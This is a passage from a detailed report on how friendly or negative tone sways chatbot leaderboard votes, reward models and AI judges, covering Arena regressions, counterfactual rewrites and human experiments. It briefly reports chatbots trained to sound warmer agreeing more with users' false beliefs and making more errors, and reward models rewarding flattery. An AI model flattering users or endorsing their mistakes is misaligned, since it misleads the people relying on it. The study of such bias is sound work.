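| Very positive | Excited, very cheerful | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | Friendly, supportive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | Calm, factual | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | Mildly critical or dismissive | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | Angry, sarcastic, strongly dismissive | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emoji count | Number of emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

In the full regression, length had a coefficient of 0.2381, headers 0.0290, lists 0.0201 and bold text 0.0135. The coefficient for length was more than five times that of any tone level.

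Positive replies did better than neutral ones, and mildly negative replies did worst. Emojis made almost no difference once the regression included tone, but that could partly reflect how the emoji feature was calculated. If the researchers again divided the difference in emoji counts by their sum, a reply with one emoji and a reply with forty would both get the maximum value against a reply with none.

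When the regression left out length and formatting, the coefficients for very positive, positive and neutral tone all moved further from zero, by about 50% to 80%. It isn't obvious which set of coefficients is better. If warm replies are longer because they contain more information, length belongs in the regression. But encouraging sentences also make a reply longer, and if voters like the reply for those sentences, holding length fixed removes some of the effect of tone.

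Adjusting for style, tone and emojis lowered the ranks of xAI's Grok-3 and of Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental, a chat version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7. Chen and colleagues associate the two models that dropped with strong stylistic and emotional appeal. Because the adjustment also includes length, the drops don't show how much of either model's original rank was due to tone.

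Both chatbots still do well without any statistical adjustment. The announcement of LMArena's ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, lists the top ten from a basic Bradley-Terry fit to votes from April to July 2025. Grok-3 scores 1071 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental 1067, a little ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1061.

### Raw win rates between tones

Chen and colleagues also counted how often replies in one tone beat replies in another. Each figure below is the share of votes that went to the tone at the start of the row.

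| | vs very negative | vs negative | vs neutral | vs positive | vs very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Very positive replies beat every other kind, including neutral replies (64% of the time) and negative ones (78%). Surprisingly, very negative replies beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%. The researchers think this is probably because some users ask chatbots to roast them, and then prefer the one that does it properly.

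The examples that LMArena published with the rubric suggest another reason. In the very negative example, the chatbot is asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it bluntly but correctly calls the question nonsense. In the negative example, it corrects the user's wording in a riddle about how many sisters a girl has, then answers seven when the correct answer is one. In the neutral example, it fails to write the requested sentence. Five examples are too few to show much about the votes, but a very negative tone may often come from a chatbot firmly rejecting a false premise, and voters may be rewarding it for being right.

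To convert a win rate to Elo points, take the log-odds and multiply by 400/ln(10), or about 174. For very positive against neutral,

ln(0.64/0.36) × 174 ≈ 100 points.

On the leaderboard, 100 points can separate a leading chatbot from one well down the table. A developer couldn't expect to gain that much by making a neutral chatbot very cheerful, because the win rates don't adjust for which chatbots wrote the replies, and the stronger chatbots may also be more cheerful. The win rates also don't adjust for the length of the replies or what the user asked.

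The regression coefficients point to a much smaller effect, although converting them takes some guesswork. Assume that each coefficient is the effect of one standard deviation, which is the usual meaning after normalising. Assume also that a fifth of replies are very positive and two fifths neutral, and that the tones of the two replies in a battle are independent. The difference between two yes-or-no features has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)), where *p* is the share of replies with the feature. This gives 0.57 for very positive and 0.69 for neutral, so the advantage of a very positive reply over a neutral one is

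0.0285/0.57 + 0.0258/0.69 ≈ 0.09,

or a 52% win rate and about 15 Elo points. With the coefficients from the ablation, it is about 24 points. Different shares would change these figures, but they would have to be extreme to bring the effect anywhere near 100. On these assumptions, most of the drop from 100 points occurs even before length and formatting enter the regression, which suggests that much of the raw advantage comes from which chatbots write cheerfully.

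This calculation also shows why the coefficient of −0.0034 for very negative replies is hard to interpret. If a tone is rare, its feature has a small standard deviation, so even a large effect on the battles where it occurs would produce a small coefficient.

An analysis of length found a similar drop. On a personal blog, Andy Liu (2026) predicted the winners of about 98,000 Arena battles from 11 features of the text, but not the chatbots' identities. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 across all battles to 0.14 in close ones, where the chatbots' overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Much of the apparent benefit of long replies therefore came from stronger chatbots writing more. The features still had some predictive value in close battles. Given a random win and a random loss from these battles, the model ranked the win higher 58.5% of the time, compared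 with 65.6% across all battles.

### Whether the leaderboard adjusts for tone in 2026

Chen and colleagues wrote that they would soon add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard. Arena still had that statement on its website in October 2026, but seems never to have added the control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has no entry about sentiment control from July 2025 onwards, although LMArena (2025) said in its leaderboard policy that, as of September 2025, it was logging all changes of method there. Arena's published archive of past leaderboards includes versions of the text, vision, search and document boards with and without style control, but none with sentiment control. When LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations, the data it supplied for style control consisted of token and Markdown counts. Arena's *FAQ* mentions style control but not tone.

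Arena's operators still add terms to the regression when they find a bias. In May 2026, they began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat. Voters in these battles favoured the reply on the left, and chatbots had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias.

Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a rival leaderboard. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) lists tone among the stylistic elements that can sway users, but its regression adjusts only for length, Markdown and loading time. The scores on both leaderboards therefore still include most of the effect of a friendly tone.

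### Noisy tone scores

Part of the effect of tone can stay in the scores even when the model includes a tone term. Suppose one step of warmth is really worth 0.4, but random measurement error means that only 60% of the variation in measured tone between battles of the same two chatbots is real. The error weakens the association between measured tone and votes, so the fitted γ will be about 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

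Over thousands of replies, random errors mostly cancel out, so the measured difference between the chatbots' average tones will be about right. The regression therefore subtracts 0.24 for each step of that difference when it should subtract 0.40. The amount left in the scores is roughly

(1 − reliability) × γ × difference in average tone,

where reliability is the 60%. A chatbot that is one step warmer than its rivals keeps 0.16, or about 28 Elo points, on a leaderboard that claims to have removed the effect of tone. More votes won't help, since they only make the estimate of 0.24 more precise. A researcher who knows the reliability, for instance from having people rate a sample of the replies, can divide by it to recover 0.4.

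Chen and colleagues don't report such a check. Their instrument gives one level to a whole conversation, so the label can't reflect a change from friendly to irritable. The choice of rater can also matter a great deal. When LMArena changed the language model that sorts prompts into categories, far fewer prompts counted as instruction following, mainly because the new model was stricter. A different tone rater might move the line between neutral and positive in the same way.

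Errors that aren't random can instead make the regression adjust too much. If Gemini tends to label correct replies as friendlier than they are, the tone term will partly measure correctness. The regression will then remove some of the effect of correctness from the chatbots' scores, which will lower accurate chatbots in the ranking.

### Subtracting quality along with tone

Over-adjustment removes something the score should include. It happens when tone is a mediator, even if tone is measured perfectly. Suppose a chatbot is good at noticing when users are upset and answers them gently. It wins 65% of such conversations against an otherwise equal rival, a score difference of 0.62. If its gentler tone counts as one step of warmth and γ is 0.4, the adjusted difference is 0.22, which corresponds to a 55% win rate. The adjustment removes about two thirds of a lead that the chatbot earned by understanding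 users better.

Scale AI's adjustment for loading time may have had this effect on chatbots that reason at length before they answer. Users favoured slower replies, and Scale AI suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought. With loading time as the only adjustment, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 2nd place to 7th with extended thinking, and from 2nd to 4th without it. If users favoured slower replies only because the wait impressed them, the adjustment is right. But the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on harder prompts, so some of the waiting time went into better answers, and holding loading time fixed can remove the credit for those too. Scale AI doesn't call this over-adjustment, and its data can't separate the two explanations.

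An analyst cannot tell from the votes how much of a chatbot's warmth was part of a good answer, so she has to decide based on what the score is for. A company choosing a chatbot for a bereavement helpline should probably leave the effect of tone in the score, while one choosing a chatbot to check contracts has good reason to remove it.

### One coefficient for many kinds of prompt

A single γ also assumes that warmth has the same value whatever the user asks. Suppose it varies like this:

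| Type of prompt | Share of battles | Value of one step of warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Personal conversations | 20% | 0.8 |
| Everyday questions | 60% | 0.2 |
| Dangerous requests | 20% | −0.6 |

If tone varies equally in all three groups, the fitted coefficient will be about 0.16. A chatbot that is one step warmer than its rivals in personal conversations gains 0.8 in them, and the adjustment removes only 0.16. For dangerous requests, the adjustment goes in the wrong direction. A chatbot that refuses them one step more coldly than its rivals gains 0.6, and the adjustment adds another 0.16 to compensate for its coldness.

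One remedy is stratifying, which means fitting a separate regression for each type of prompt. Each chatbot then gets its own score and each tone its own value within every type. The other is to use interaction terms, which let γ differ between types while each chatbot keeps a single score:

s_A − s_B + γ_type(t_A − t_B)

Interaction terms need fewer votes than stratifying because all the battles help to estimate the scores. Stratifying is safer if a chatbot is much better at some types of prompt than others, because interaction terms are then misleading. With either method, the types should depend only on the prompt. Using "refusals" as a type would mean sorting battles by what the chatbots did, which is part of what voters are judging.

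In August 2025, Arena's operators noticed that style had different effects on the leaderboard for chatbots that search the web. They switched that leaderboard's default back to the basic Bradley-Terry model while they studied the problem. Adjusting with a coefficient from a different kind of conversation could have been worse than not adjusting.

### Matching on length

Length has such a large weight that a small mistake in modelling it could distort the much smaller tone coefficients. The regression assumes that each increase in the length feature has the same effect on the log-odds, but users may prefer a 300-word reply to a 100-word one and still dislike one of 3,000 words. Scale AI found that a reply 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If length had the same effect in both directions and nothing else mattered, the two figures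 would add up to 100%. Ties account for at least some of the shortfall, but a simple length term may still fit badly for such large differences in length.

Matching avoids the need to model length. The analyst keeps only battles whose replies are nearly equal in length, say within 10%, and estimates the effect of tone from those. This discards most of the data, and the remaining battles may involve unusual prompts, such as requests for exactly 200 words.

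Matching replies by length can also make warmth look less attractive than it would if the chatbot had added the warm words to a complete answer. If a warm reply and a flat reply both have 100 words, and the warm one uses 25 of them for a greeting and encouragement, it has only 75 left for the answer. Voters who prefer the flat reply may be choosing it for its fuller answer.

### What the regression leaves out

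None of these remedies corrects for features that nobody measured. Warm replies may also be funnier, more willing to agree with the user, or better informed, and small differences of this kind could explain an effect as small as the one estimated for tone. Suppose being right adds 1 to a reply's log-odds of winning, so that a right reply beats an equally warm wrong one 73% of the time. Even if voters were indifferent to tone, very positive replies would then get the whole estimated advantage of 0.09 by being right about 9 percentage points more often than neutral replies from comparable chatbots.

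Adding features reduces the risk only if they measure what they are supposed to. Liu included a sycophancy score, found no significant relationship with winning (p = 0.72), and concluded that flattery doesn't predict Arena wins. But a score based on surface features of the text would miss a chatbot that flatters users by quietly accepting their mistakes, so agreement could still explain some of the votes for friendly replies.

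Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their analysis "remains observational" and that positive sentiment may go along with the quality of the answer. LMSYS had acknowledged the same problem with length, giving the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes a reply both longer and better. It hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. A trial of tone would have to show voters a warmer or colder version of the same answer, chosen at random, which requires rewriting replies without changing their content.

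## Rewriting the tone while keeping the content

A counterfactual rewrite is a version of a reply that differs from the original in a single attribute, such as tone. If the two versions have the same content, better content can't be the reason one scores higher.

Researchers can show the two versions to people, an AI judge or a reward model. Reward models are the easiest to test because they can score thousands of replies cheaply.

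### The average treatment effect

Statisticians call the average change that such an edit produces the average treatment effect (ATE). Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define it for a reward model as

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

X is a prompt, Y(1) is a reply that has the attribute, such as a positive tone, and Y(0) is the same reply without it. R is the reward model's score, and E is the average over all prompts and replies. With human judges, R could be a rating out of ten.

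The difficulty is that a dataset contains only one of the two versions of each reply. Someone has to write the other.

The effect of changing a reply's tone can also depend on its original tone. Making a curt answer about train times friendlier may add little, while making a condolence message curt may ruin it. Reber and colleagues therefore define separate average effects for replies that already have the attribute and replies that lack it. The average treatment effect (ATE) combines the two, weighted by each group's share of the dataset.

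A treatment effect measures how much tone affects the judge's scores, but not whether it should affect them. For the user who had to cancel her dead mother's phone contract, a higher score for the gentler version would be correct.

### Naive comparison, single rewrite, double rewrite

Subtracting the average score of the negative replies from that of the positive ones is a naive way to estimate the effect of tone, because the positive replies may be better in other ways. The sentiment-only baseline has the same weakness.

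A researcher can avoid that weakness by having a language model rewrite each reply once, turning positive replies negative and negative replies positive, and then comparing each original with its rewrite. But language models rarely change only the tone. They also correct spelling, tidy the formatting and make the prose a little more formal, and all of these changes may raise the reward model's score.

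Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting everything twice:

1. Rewrite each reply to the opposite tone, with an instruction to change nothing else.
2. Rewrite the result back to the original tone.
3. Score both rewrites and ignore the original.
4. Subtract the negative rewrite's score from the positive rewrite's, and average over all replies.

If Re(y, 1) is a positive rewrite of reply y and Re(y, 0) a negative one, the difference for a reply that started out positive is

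R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

and for one that started out negative it is

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Both texts in each comparison have been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling and tidy formatting, and these side effects should cancel.

A test with a known answer shows the three methods at work. Reber and colleagues took film reviews from IMDb and asked how much starting with a vowel raises a review's score. The true effect should be about zero. They then planted typos, but only in the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o did the rewriting, and an open reward model called FsfairX gave these scores to two of the reviews:

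| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, typos in 30% of words | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The naive estimate from these two reviews alone is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, so opening with a vowel appears to lower the score substantially. The single rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. GPT-4o also corrected typos when it changed the opening, so this estimate includes the effect of the typos as well as the vowel. The double rewrite gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05.

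The same pattern appeared in the full dataset. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

### Two assumptions that tone can break

The double rewrite is right on average only if two things hold. First, the side effects must be the same on average in both directions, so that making a reply positive changes its spelling, formatting and so on in the same way as making it negative. Second, the side effects must add to the score without interacting with anything else:

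R = R₁(prompt, tone, fixed features) + R₂(prompt, side effects)

The fixed features are those a rewrite doesn't change, such as topic and language. The two R₂ terms have the same average, so they cancel on average when the researcher subtracts one rewrite's score from the other's, leaving the difference that tone makes to R₁.

Correcting typos fits the first assumption well, because a rewriter fixes typos whichever way it is changing the text. Tone may not fit, because a model that softens a reply tends to add hedges such as "you might want to", and a model that hardens one tends to remove them. If the gentle tone raises a reward model's score by 0.3 and the extra hedges lower it by 0.2, the double rewrite will estimate the effect of tone at 0.1. Rewriting more replies will make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

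Reber and colleagues suggest testing whether side effects cancel by varying how strongly the attribute correlates with another feature in the dataset. If the estimate changes, some side effect hasn't cancelled. But this test would miss the hedges, because the gentle rewrite has them and the harsh one doesn't, whatever the original looked like. The estimate would stay at 0.1 throughout, so the researcher has to count hedges in the two sets of rewrites.

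The second assumption fails if tone affects the score more in some kinds of prose than in others. GPT-4o's rewrites tend to be slightly formal. Suppose friendliness adds 0.5 to the score of a chatty reply and 0.2 to that of a formal one. The double rewrite compares two formal versions, so it gives an estimate of 0.2 even if every reply in the dataset was chatty. Formality is also part of tone, so this side effect of rewriting changes what the researcher wants to study.

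### Length, helpfulness and real reward models

For a second test, Reber and colleagues treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and estimated how much a film review's length affected its score. Length should have little effect on such a classifier. They drew samples in which the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. The naive estimate rose as this link between length and sentiment became stronger. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, and only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the link strengthened.

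They got a similar result for helpfulness, which ought to matter to a reward model. Using HelpSteer, a dataset of replies that people rated for helpfulness and complexity, they estimated the effect of helpfulness on the scores of a reward model called ArmoRM. The naive estimate grew as they made helpful replies more likely to be complex, although the reward model had not changed. The double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant.

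On real reward models, the naive method greatly exaggerated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness compared with the double rewrite, but it gave smaller effects for sentiment. An analyst who only compared the average scores of positive and negative texts would have concluded that these reward models were less sensitive to sentiment than the rewrites suggest.

The appendix to *RATE* lists randomly chosen examples with their ArmoRM scores, enough to repeat the calculation on a tiny scale. Each number below is the estimated effect of positive sentiment on the score.

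| Examples | Naive | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten replies from HH-RLHF | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Eight film reviews | −0.003 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

The ten HH-RLHF originals have scores between 0.05 and 0.11, so 0.020 would be a large effect. But its margin of error is about 0.017, and the figure for the film reviews could easily be zero. The order of the three methods matches the main finding, but with so few texts that could be luck.

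One HH-RLHF reply shows what the second rewrite adds. In the original, the assistant apologises and asks what the user means by "task rabbit". Told to make this reply positive, GPT-4o wrote "Certainly!" and explained that Task Rabbit is a service that connects people with helpers. The score rose by 0.031, mostly because the new version answers the question. The second rewrite made the tone negative but kept the explanation, and it scored only 0.014 less than the positive one. Comparing the two rewrites therefore cuts the apparent effect of sentiment by more than half.

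### Reversing a claim and changing a tone

The double rewrite removes side effects, but it doesn't help when the requested change is itself a change of content. This is nearly always the case with film reviews, because their purpose is to judge whether a film is good, and making a positive review negative reverses that judgment.

Reber and colleagues give a full example, a review of the film *Such a Long Journey*. The original calls the film well crafted and praises the acting, complains that the story is a jumble of subplots, and recommends the film to people interested in India. The negative rewrite calls the film poorly crafted and the acting poor, and doesn't recommend it to those people. The second rewrite calls the film beautifully crafted and turns the jumble of subplots into a "rich tapestry". The original and the second rewrite both scored 0.113, and the negative rewrite scored 0.090.

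These versions give different verdicts on the same film. A reward model may score the positive one higher because it favors cheerful wording, because it has learned that people prefer praise for a film to an attack on it, or because it rates the film itself as good. We can't determine which from the difference of 0.023.

The second rewrite is also more enthusiastic than the original, because it drops the complaint about the story. If rewriting generally pushes texts to extremes, the double rewrite compares very positive reviews with very negative ones, while the naive method compares the milder reviews that people wrote. That could be one reason the naive method found smaller effects of sentiment. Another is that the negative reviews in the dataset may have been better written.

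Some reversals also produce reviews that contradict themselves. One reviewer called a film the worst movie and, out of kindness, gave it 2 points instead of 1. The positive rewrite calls it the best but keeps the 2 points. ArmoRM scored this version 0.006 *lower* than the negative second rewrite, whose text matches its rating. The reward model may well have been penalising the contradiction.

An assistant's reply is usually meant to inform or advise, so its tone and content should be easier to separate. But Reber and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make the sentiment positive or negative, and in HH-RLHF it often did so by changing the facts.

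| Subject of the reply | Negative version | Positive version | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a criminal justice degree does | It is "unable to" do this | It "prepares you" | 0.070 |
| A fish soup | "a disappointing example" | "a wonderful example" | 0.052 |
| Popular vegetables | "unpopular choices" | "unique and exciting options" | 0.018 |
| Relaxation techniques | "frustrating to try" | "great to try" | 0.008 |
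| Cigarettes | "suffering from" one a day | "enjoying" one a day | −0.003 |

The replies about the degree and the soup account for about 60% of the total effect across the ten examples. The negative version of the degree reply is false, and a good reward model should score it lower. The effect therefore includes some of the evaluative content that the experiment was meant to hold fixed. Only the last two rows come close to changing tone alone, and their effects are small. Even in those rows, "frustrating to try" could put someone off a technique that would have helped.

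Some replies have no sentiment to reverse. In one example, a user asks how to fold clothes uniformly, and the assistant asks whether they should all be the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the options became "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues took this as a warning that sentiment isn't well defined for such text, and they left HH-RLHF out of their main comparison of reward models.

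### Checking that only the tone has changed

A better instruction for assistant replies would specify the tone and require the content to stay the same. For example, suppose a user asks whether a shop will take back a kettle. A flat version reads: "No. The 30-day return period ended on Tuesday. The manufacturer's two-year warranty still covers repairs." A warm version reads: "I'm sorry, but no. The 30-day return period ended on Tuesday. Happily, the manufacturer's two-year warranty still covers repairs." Both versions make clear that the shop won't take the kettle back.

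A harsh version is harder to write without changing the content. "No, and you should have checked the date" adds a claim about what the user ought to have done. Harshness towards a user often consists of such claims, so researchers may have to compare only flat and warm replies, or accept that the harsh versions contain slightly more content.

Reber and colleagues concede that nobody can check a rewrite against the perfect counterfactual, so judging its quality is partly subjective. They found reading the rewrites sufficient. For tone, it would be worth checking several things separately:

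| What must stay the same | How to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | List the claims in each version and compare the lists | "able to" becomes "unable to" |
| Advice | Ask readers what the user should do next | "See a doctor today" becomes "you may wish to see a doctor" |
| Certainty | Count hedges and ask readers how sure the assistant sounds | "This is safe" becomes "this should be fine" |
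| Decision to answer or refuse | Label each version as an answer, a refusal or a question | A request for clarification becomes an answer |
| Length | Count the words | The warm version gains two sentences |

Automatic similarity scores are a limited check on whether a rewrite has kept the content. *Style over Substance* (2026), which tests whether AI peer reviewers respond to the way a scientific paper is written, reports that between 57% and 80% of matched sentences stayed identical after rewriting. It also measures similarity in meaning and vocabulary. Such scores can rule out wholesale changes, but a long reply could still score high with its main claim reversed, because replacing "able" with "unable" changes only one word.

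Human readers notice when a rewrite changes the content. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), a study of rewriting with one of Microsoft's small language models, people generally accepted reordered sentences and substituted words. They strongly penalised subtle changes to the facts or implied intent, as well as inferences the original didn't support.

These readers must not know the purpose of the study, and preferably should not see the other version. Anyone who sees a warm and a cold reply side by side may credit the warm one with better content, which is the halo effect the researcher is trying to measure. It is safer to give each reader one version and ask a few questions about it, such as whether the shop will accept the kettle and who will repair it. If the answers differ between versions, the content has changed. A separate group can rate the tone to confirm that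 it differs.

The researcher can match the lengths without cutting the answer by adding a neutral sentence to the flat version, such as one that restates the question. Some annotators will find that sentence tedious, so it makes sense to test the flat version both with and without it.

Some replies cannot be given a new tone without changing their content, such as the one Oprea and Bâra reproduce in which the assistant says it is glad that the user enjoys drinking. The researcher has to drop these replies and report how many there were, because the estimated effect then applies only to replies whose tone can change separately from their content.

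*Style over Substance* also includes a control condition in which an effect should appear. With ordinary instructions, the AI reviewers preferred the version in native-sounding English in 17% of comparisons and the non-native version in 21%, a difference well within chance. When told explicitly to consider style, they chose the native version in 44% and the non-native version in 10%. Without the second result, the first might have meant only that the rewrites were too alike to tell apart. A study of tone that finds no effect needs the same kind of control.

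Developers can also train reward models on rewrites, as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does. If a rewrite changes the content and nobody notices, that change becomes part of the training data.

### Experiments with people

Asking people to compare an ordinary chatbot with one trained to be warm doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because the training can also change the content of the answers. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), models that researchers retrained to sound warmer made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

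In live conversations, content can also vary along with tone. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), each participant had 18 exchanges with a chatbot whose manner varied, for instance in warmth and competence, and rated it on qualities such as trust and usefulness. Because participants typed their own queries, the content of the replies varied too. *Polite But Boring* (2026) controlled content more tightly. Its 158 participants chatted with a bot that delivered its final message in one of three styles, including direct and polite, and then rated the experience.

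Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, come closer to a counterfactual rewrite. They gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Three of the six answers were wrong. For half of the design, each participant was randomly assigned either a neutral chatbot or a warm one for all six questions. Participants could question the chatbot further or look things up elsewhere.

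The researchers generated the neutral answers first, then had the warm chatbot rewrite them, so that both groups got the same facts and the same mistakes. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth on a seven-point scale and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral one came across as fairly warm.

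| Outcome | Coefficient for the warm chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.72 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 0.66 | 0.057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot, all questions | 0.47 | 0.077 |
| Chose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.347 |

The coefficients are changes in log-odds. For a participant with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, a coefficient of 0.72 raises the chance to 67%, though anything from about 52% to 80% would fit the data.

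Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth increased agreement with wrong answers, but the effect on right answers was almost the same size and narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold. A simpler reading is that people agree somewhat more with a warm chatbot whether or not it is right. Even for that, the evidence is modest, because the estimate for all questions together isn't statistically significant.

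When the chatbot was wrong, people in the warm group didn't give significantly fewer right answers. This is less surprising given that each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick another wrong one. The warm group also didn't look things up significantly less often. The researchers excluded people who rushed through the survey and gave the chatbot's answer every time. If warmth made some people do that, the exclusions would have hidden part of its effect.

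By the checks above, the rewrites were good but not perfect. The facts stayed the same, but the warm answers gained an opening and a closing line. The opening "Amazing question!" also flatters the user, and the closing line offers more help, which is arguably content rather than tone. The researchers could control only the first answer to each question, but most participants never replied to the chatbot.

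More importantly for preference labels, nobody in this experiment compared two replies. A person could agree with a warm answer but still prefer another because the emojis were irritating. The result does make it more plausible that a friendly tone biases labels by causing annotators to miss mistakes. Hosking and colleagues found something similar for an assertive tone.

The direct experiment would show annotators both versions of a reply, in random order, and ask which is better. It should allow ties, because a forced choice between two replies with the same content turns even a slight preference for one tone into a label. Some pairs should also differ in correctness, because an annotator who chooses the warmer reply when the content is identical may never let warmth outweigh a mistake.

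This would show whether a very positive reply's win rate over a neutral one is closer to the 64% in the raw Chatbot Arena votes or the 52% that the regression suggested. If tone alone produced a 64% win rate, about 100 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance threshold. If it produced a 52% win rate, the same chance would require about 4,900.

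## What reward models, AI judges and probes learn from the labels

If preference labels link tone to preference, a system trained on them can learn that link.

### Scoring every one-word reply

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The tokens included words, parts of words, emojis and scraps of computer code. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 had about 256,000. Nine of the ten models were among the top 20 on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models.

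Two models from the same developer gave quite different scores. The one built on Gemma gave high scores to "LOVE" (4.56) and "wonder" (4.09), and its lowest to slurs and words such as "murderers" (−9.50). The one built on Llama scored "freedom" (3.36) above "love" (2.28) and gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of code. The Gemma model also scored "miraculous" very slightly above "miracle", although only "miracle" names a thing.

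To measure sentiment, the researchers looked up the tokens in two word lists, one of which was AFINN. The models gave higher scores to words that were more positive. The researchers then fitted separate lines of score against sentiment for the positive and negative words. In eight of the ten models, the line for positive words was steeper, so the same difference in sentiment changed the score more among positive words than among negative ones.

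They repeated the test with two other questions. Asking for the "best" thing gave much the same result, with a steeper line for positive words in nine of the ten models. When they asked for the "worst" thing, negative words got the higher scores. The line was then steeper for negative words on average, but in only five of the ten models, so a few models with large differences probably account for the average.

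Christian and colleagues suggest that how developers collect labels could contribute to the greater sensitivity to positive words. Annotators usually say which reply is better and seldom which is worse, and people attend more to good features when a question is framed positively. This explanation is plausible but untested. The Bradley-Terry formula treats "A is better" and "B is worse" as the same observation, so the wording of the question could matter only if it changes which reply people choose.

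### Sensitivity to sentiment and bias towards it

A good reward model should give positive words higher scores here, because the greatest thing ever is presumably something pleasant, so "love" is a better answer than "murderers". The scores reverse for the worst thing, which shows that they depend on the question and that the reward models don't simply add points for pleasant words.

They could still do some of both. Suppose a word's score depends on how well it answers the question and also on a fixed bonus for positive sentiment. Let *a* be the effect of one step of sentiment through the quality of the answer, and *b* the bonus per step. The slopes would be

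best thing: a + b

worst thing: −a + b

If a reward model had slopes of 0.5 and −0.3, *a* would be 0.4 and *b* would be 0.1. With no bonus, the two slopes would be equal in size and opposite in sign. The calculation assumes that a good answer to one question is an equally bad answer to the other. This is only partly true, since many tokens scored badly on both questions and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both.

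Even a clear bonus for positive one-word replies wouldn't show that a reward model prefers a friendly tone, because the sentiment of a single word comes almost entirely from its topic. The test can't show whether the model would score a warm explanation of a tax form above a flat one. Comparing rewritten versions of the same reply tests this more directly. Reber and colleagues found that ArmoRM, one of the ten models here, scored positive versions higher, but many of their rewrites also changed the facts.

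In the vocabulary test, both of the models described above gave very low scores to words for minority groups, and the Llama model ranked "homosexual" near the bottom of its vocabulary. Christian and colleagues think that such words appear disproportionately in rejected replies in the training data, for instance in hateful text. If so, the models learned to penalize the words themselves because they occurred in bad replies. In the same way, a reward model could learn to penalize "sorry" from a dataset where people reject refusals, or to reward "glad" from one where they prefer friendly replies.

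The other result suggests that the labels don't explain every bias. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are also more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis while holding sentiment constant. The number of models with a clear frequency effect fell from ten to two for the "best" question, but was eight for the "worst" question. They suspect that the effect comes from the underlying language models, which learned from ordinary text before developers trained them on preference labels. The bias toward positive words could partly have the same origin.

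### Four tones in CALM

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CALM, a set of twelve bias tests for AI judges, including one for emotional tone.

The tone test uses school-level and competition questions in maths and science. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a good answer and a lower-quality answer to each question. It then rewrote each answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, under instructions to keep the content, length and conclusion the same. For example, the angry answer to a question about the combined price of two cars begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" but still gives the correct total of $160.

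Ye and colleagues gave the judge each original pair of answers, then the same pair with one answer rewritten. The robustness rate is the share of pairs for which the verdict stayed the same. Because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, the researchers also submitted each original pair a second time and called the share of unchanged verdicts the consistency rate.

| Judge | Same verdict after a change of tone | Same verdict on a plain repeat |
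|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.4% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 99.8% |
| GLM-4 | 67.9% | 97.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 66.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 65.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2 | 65.1% | 99.4% |

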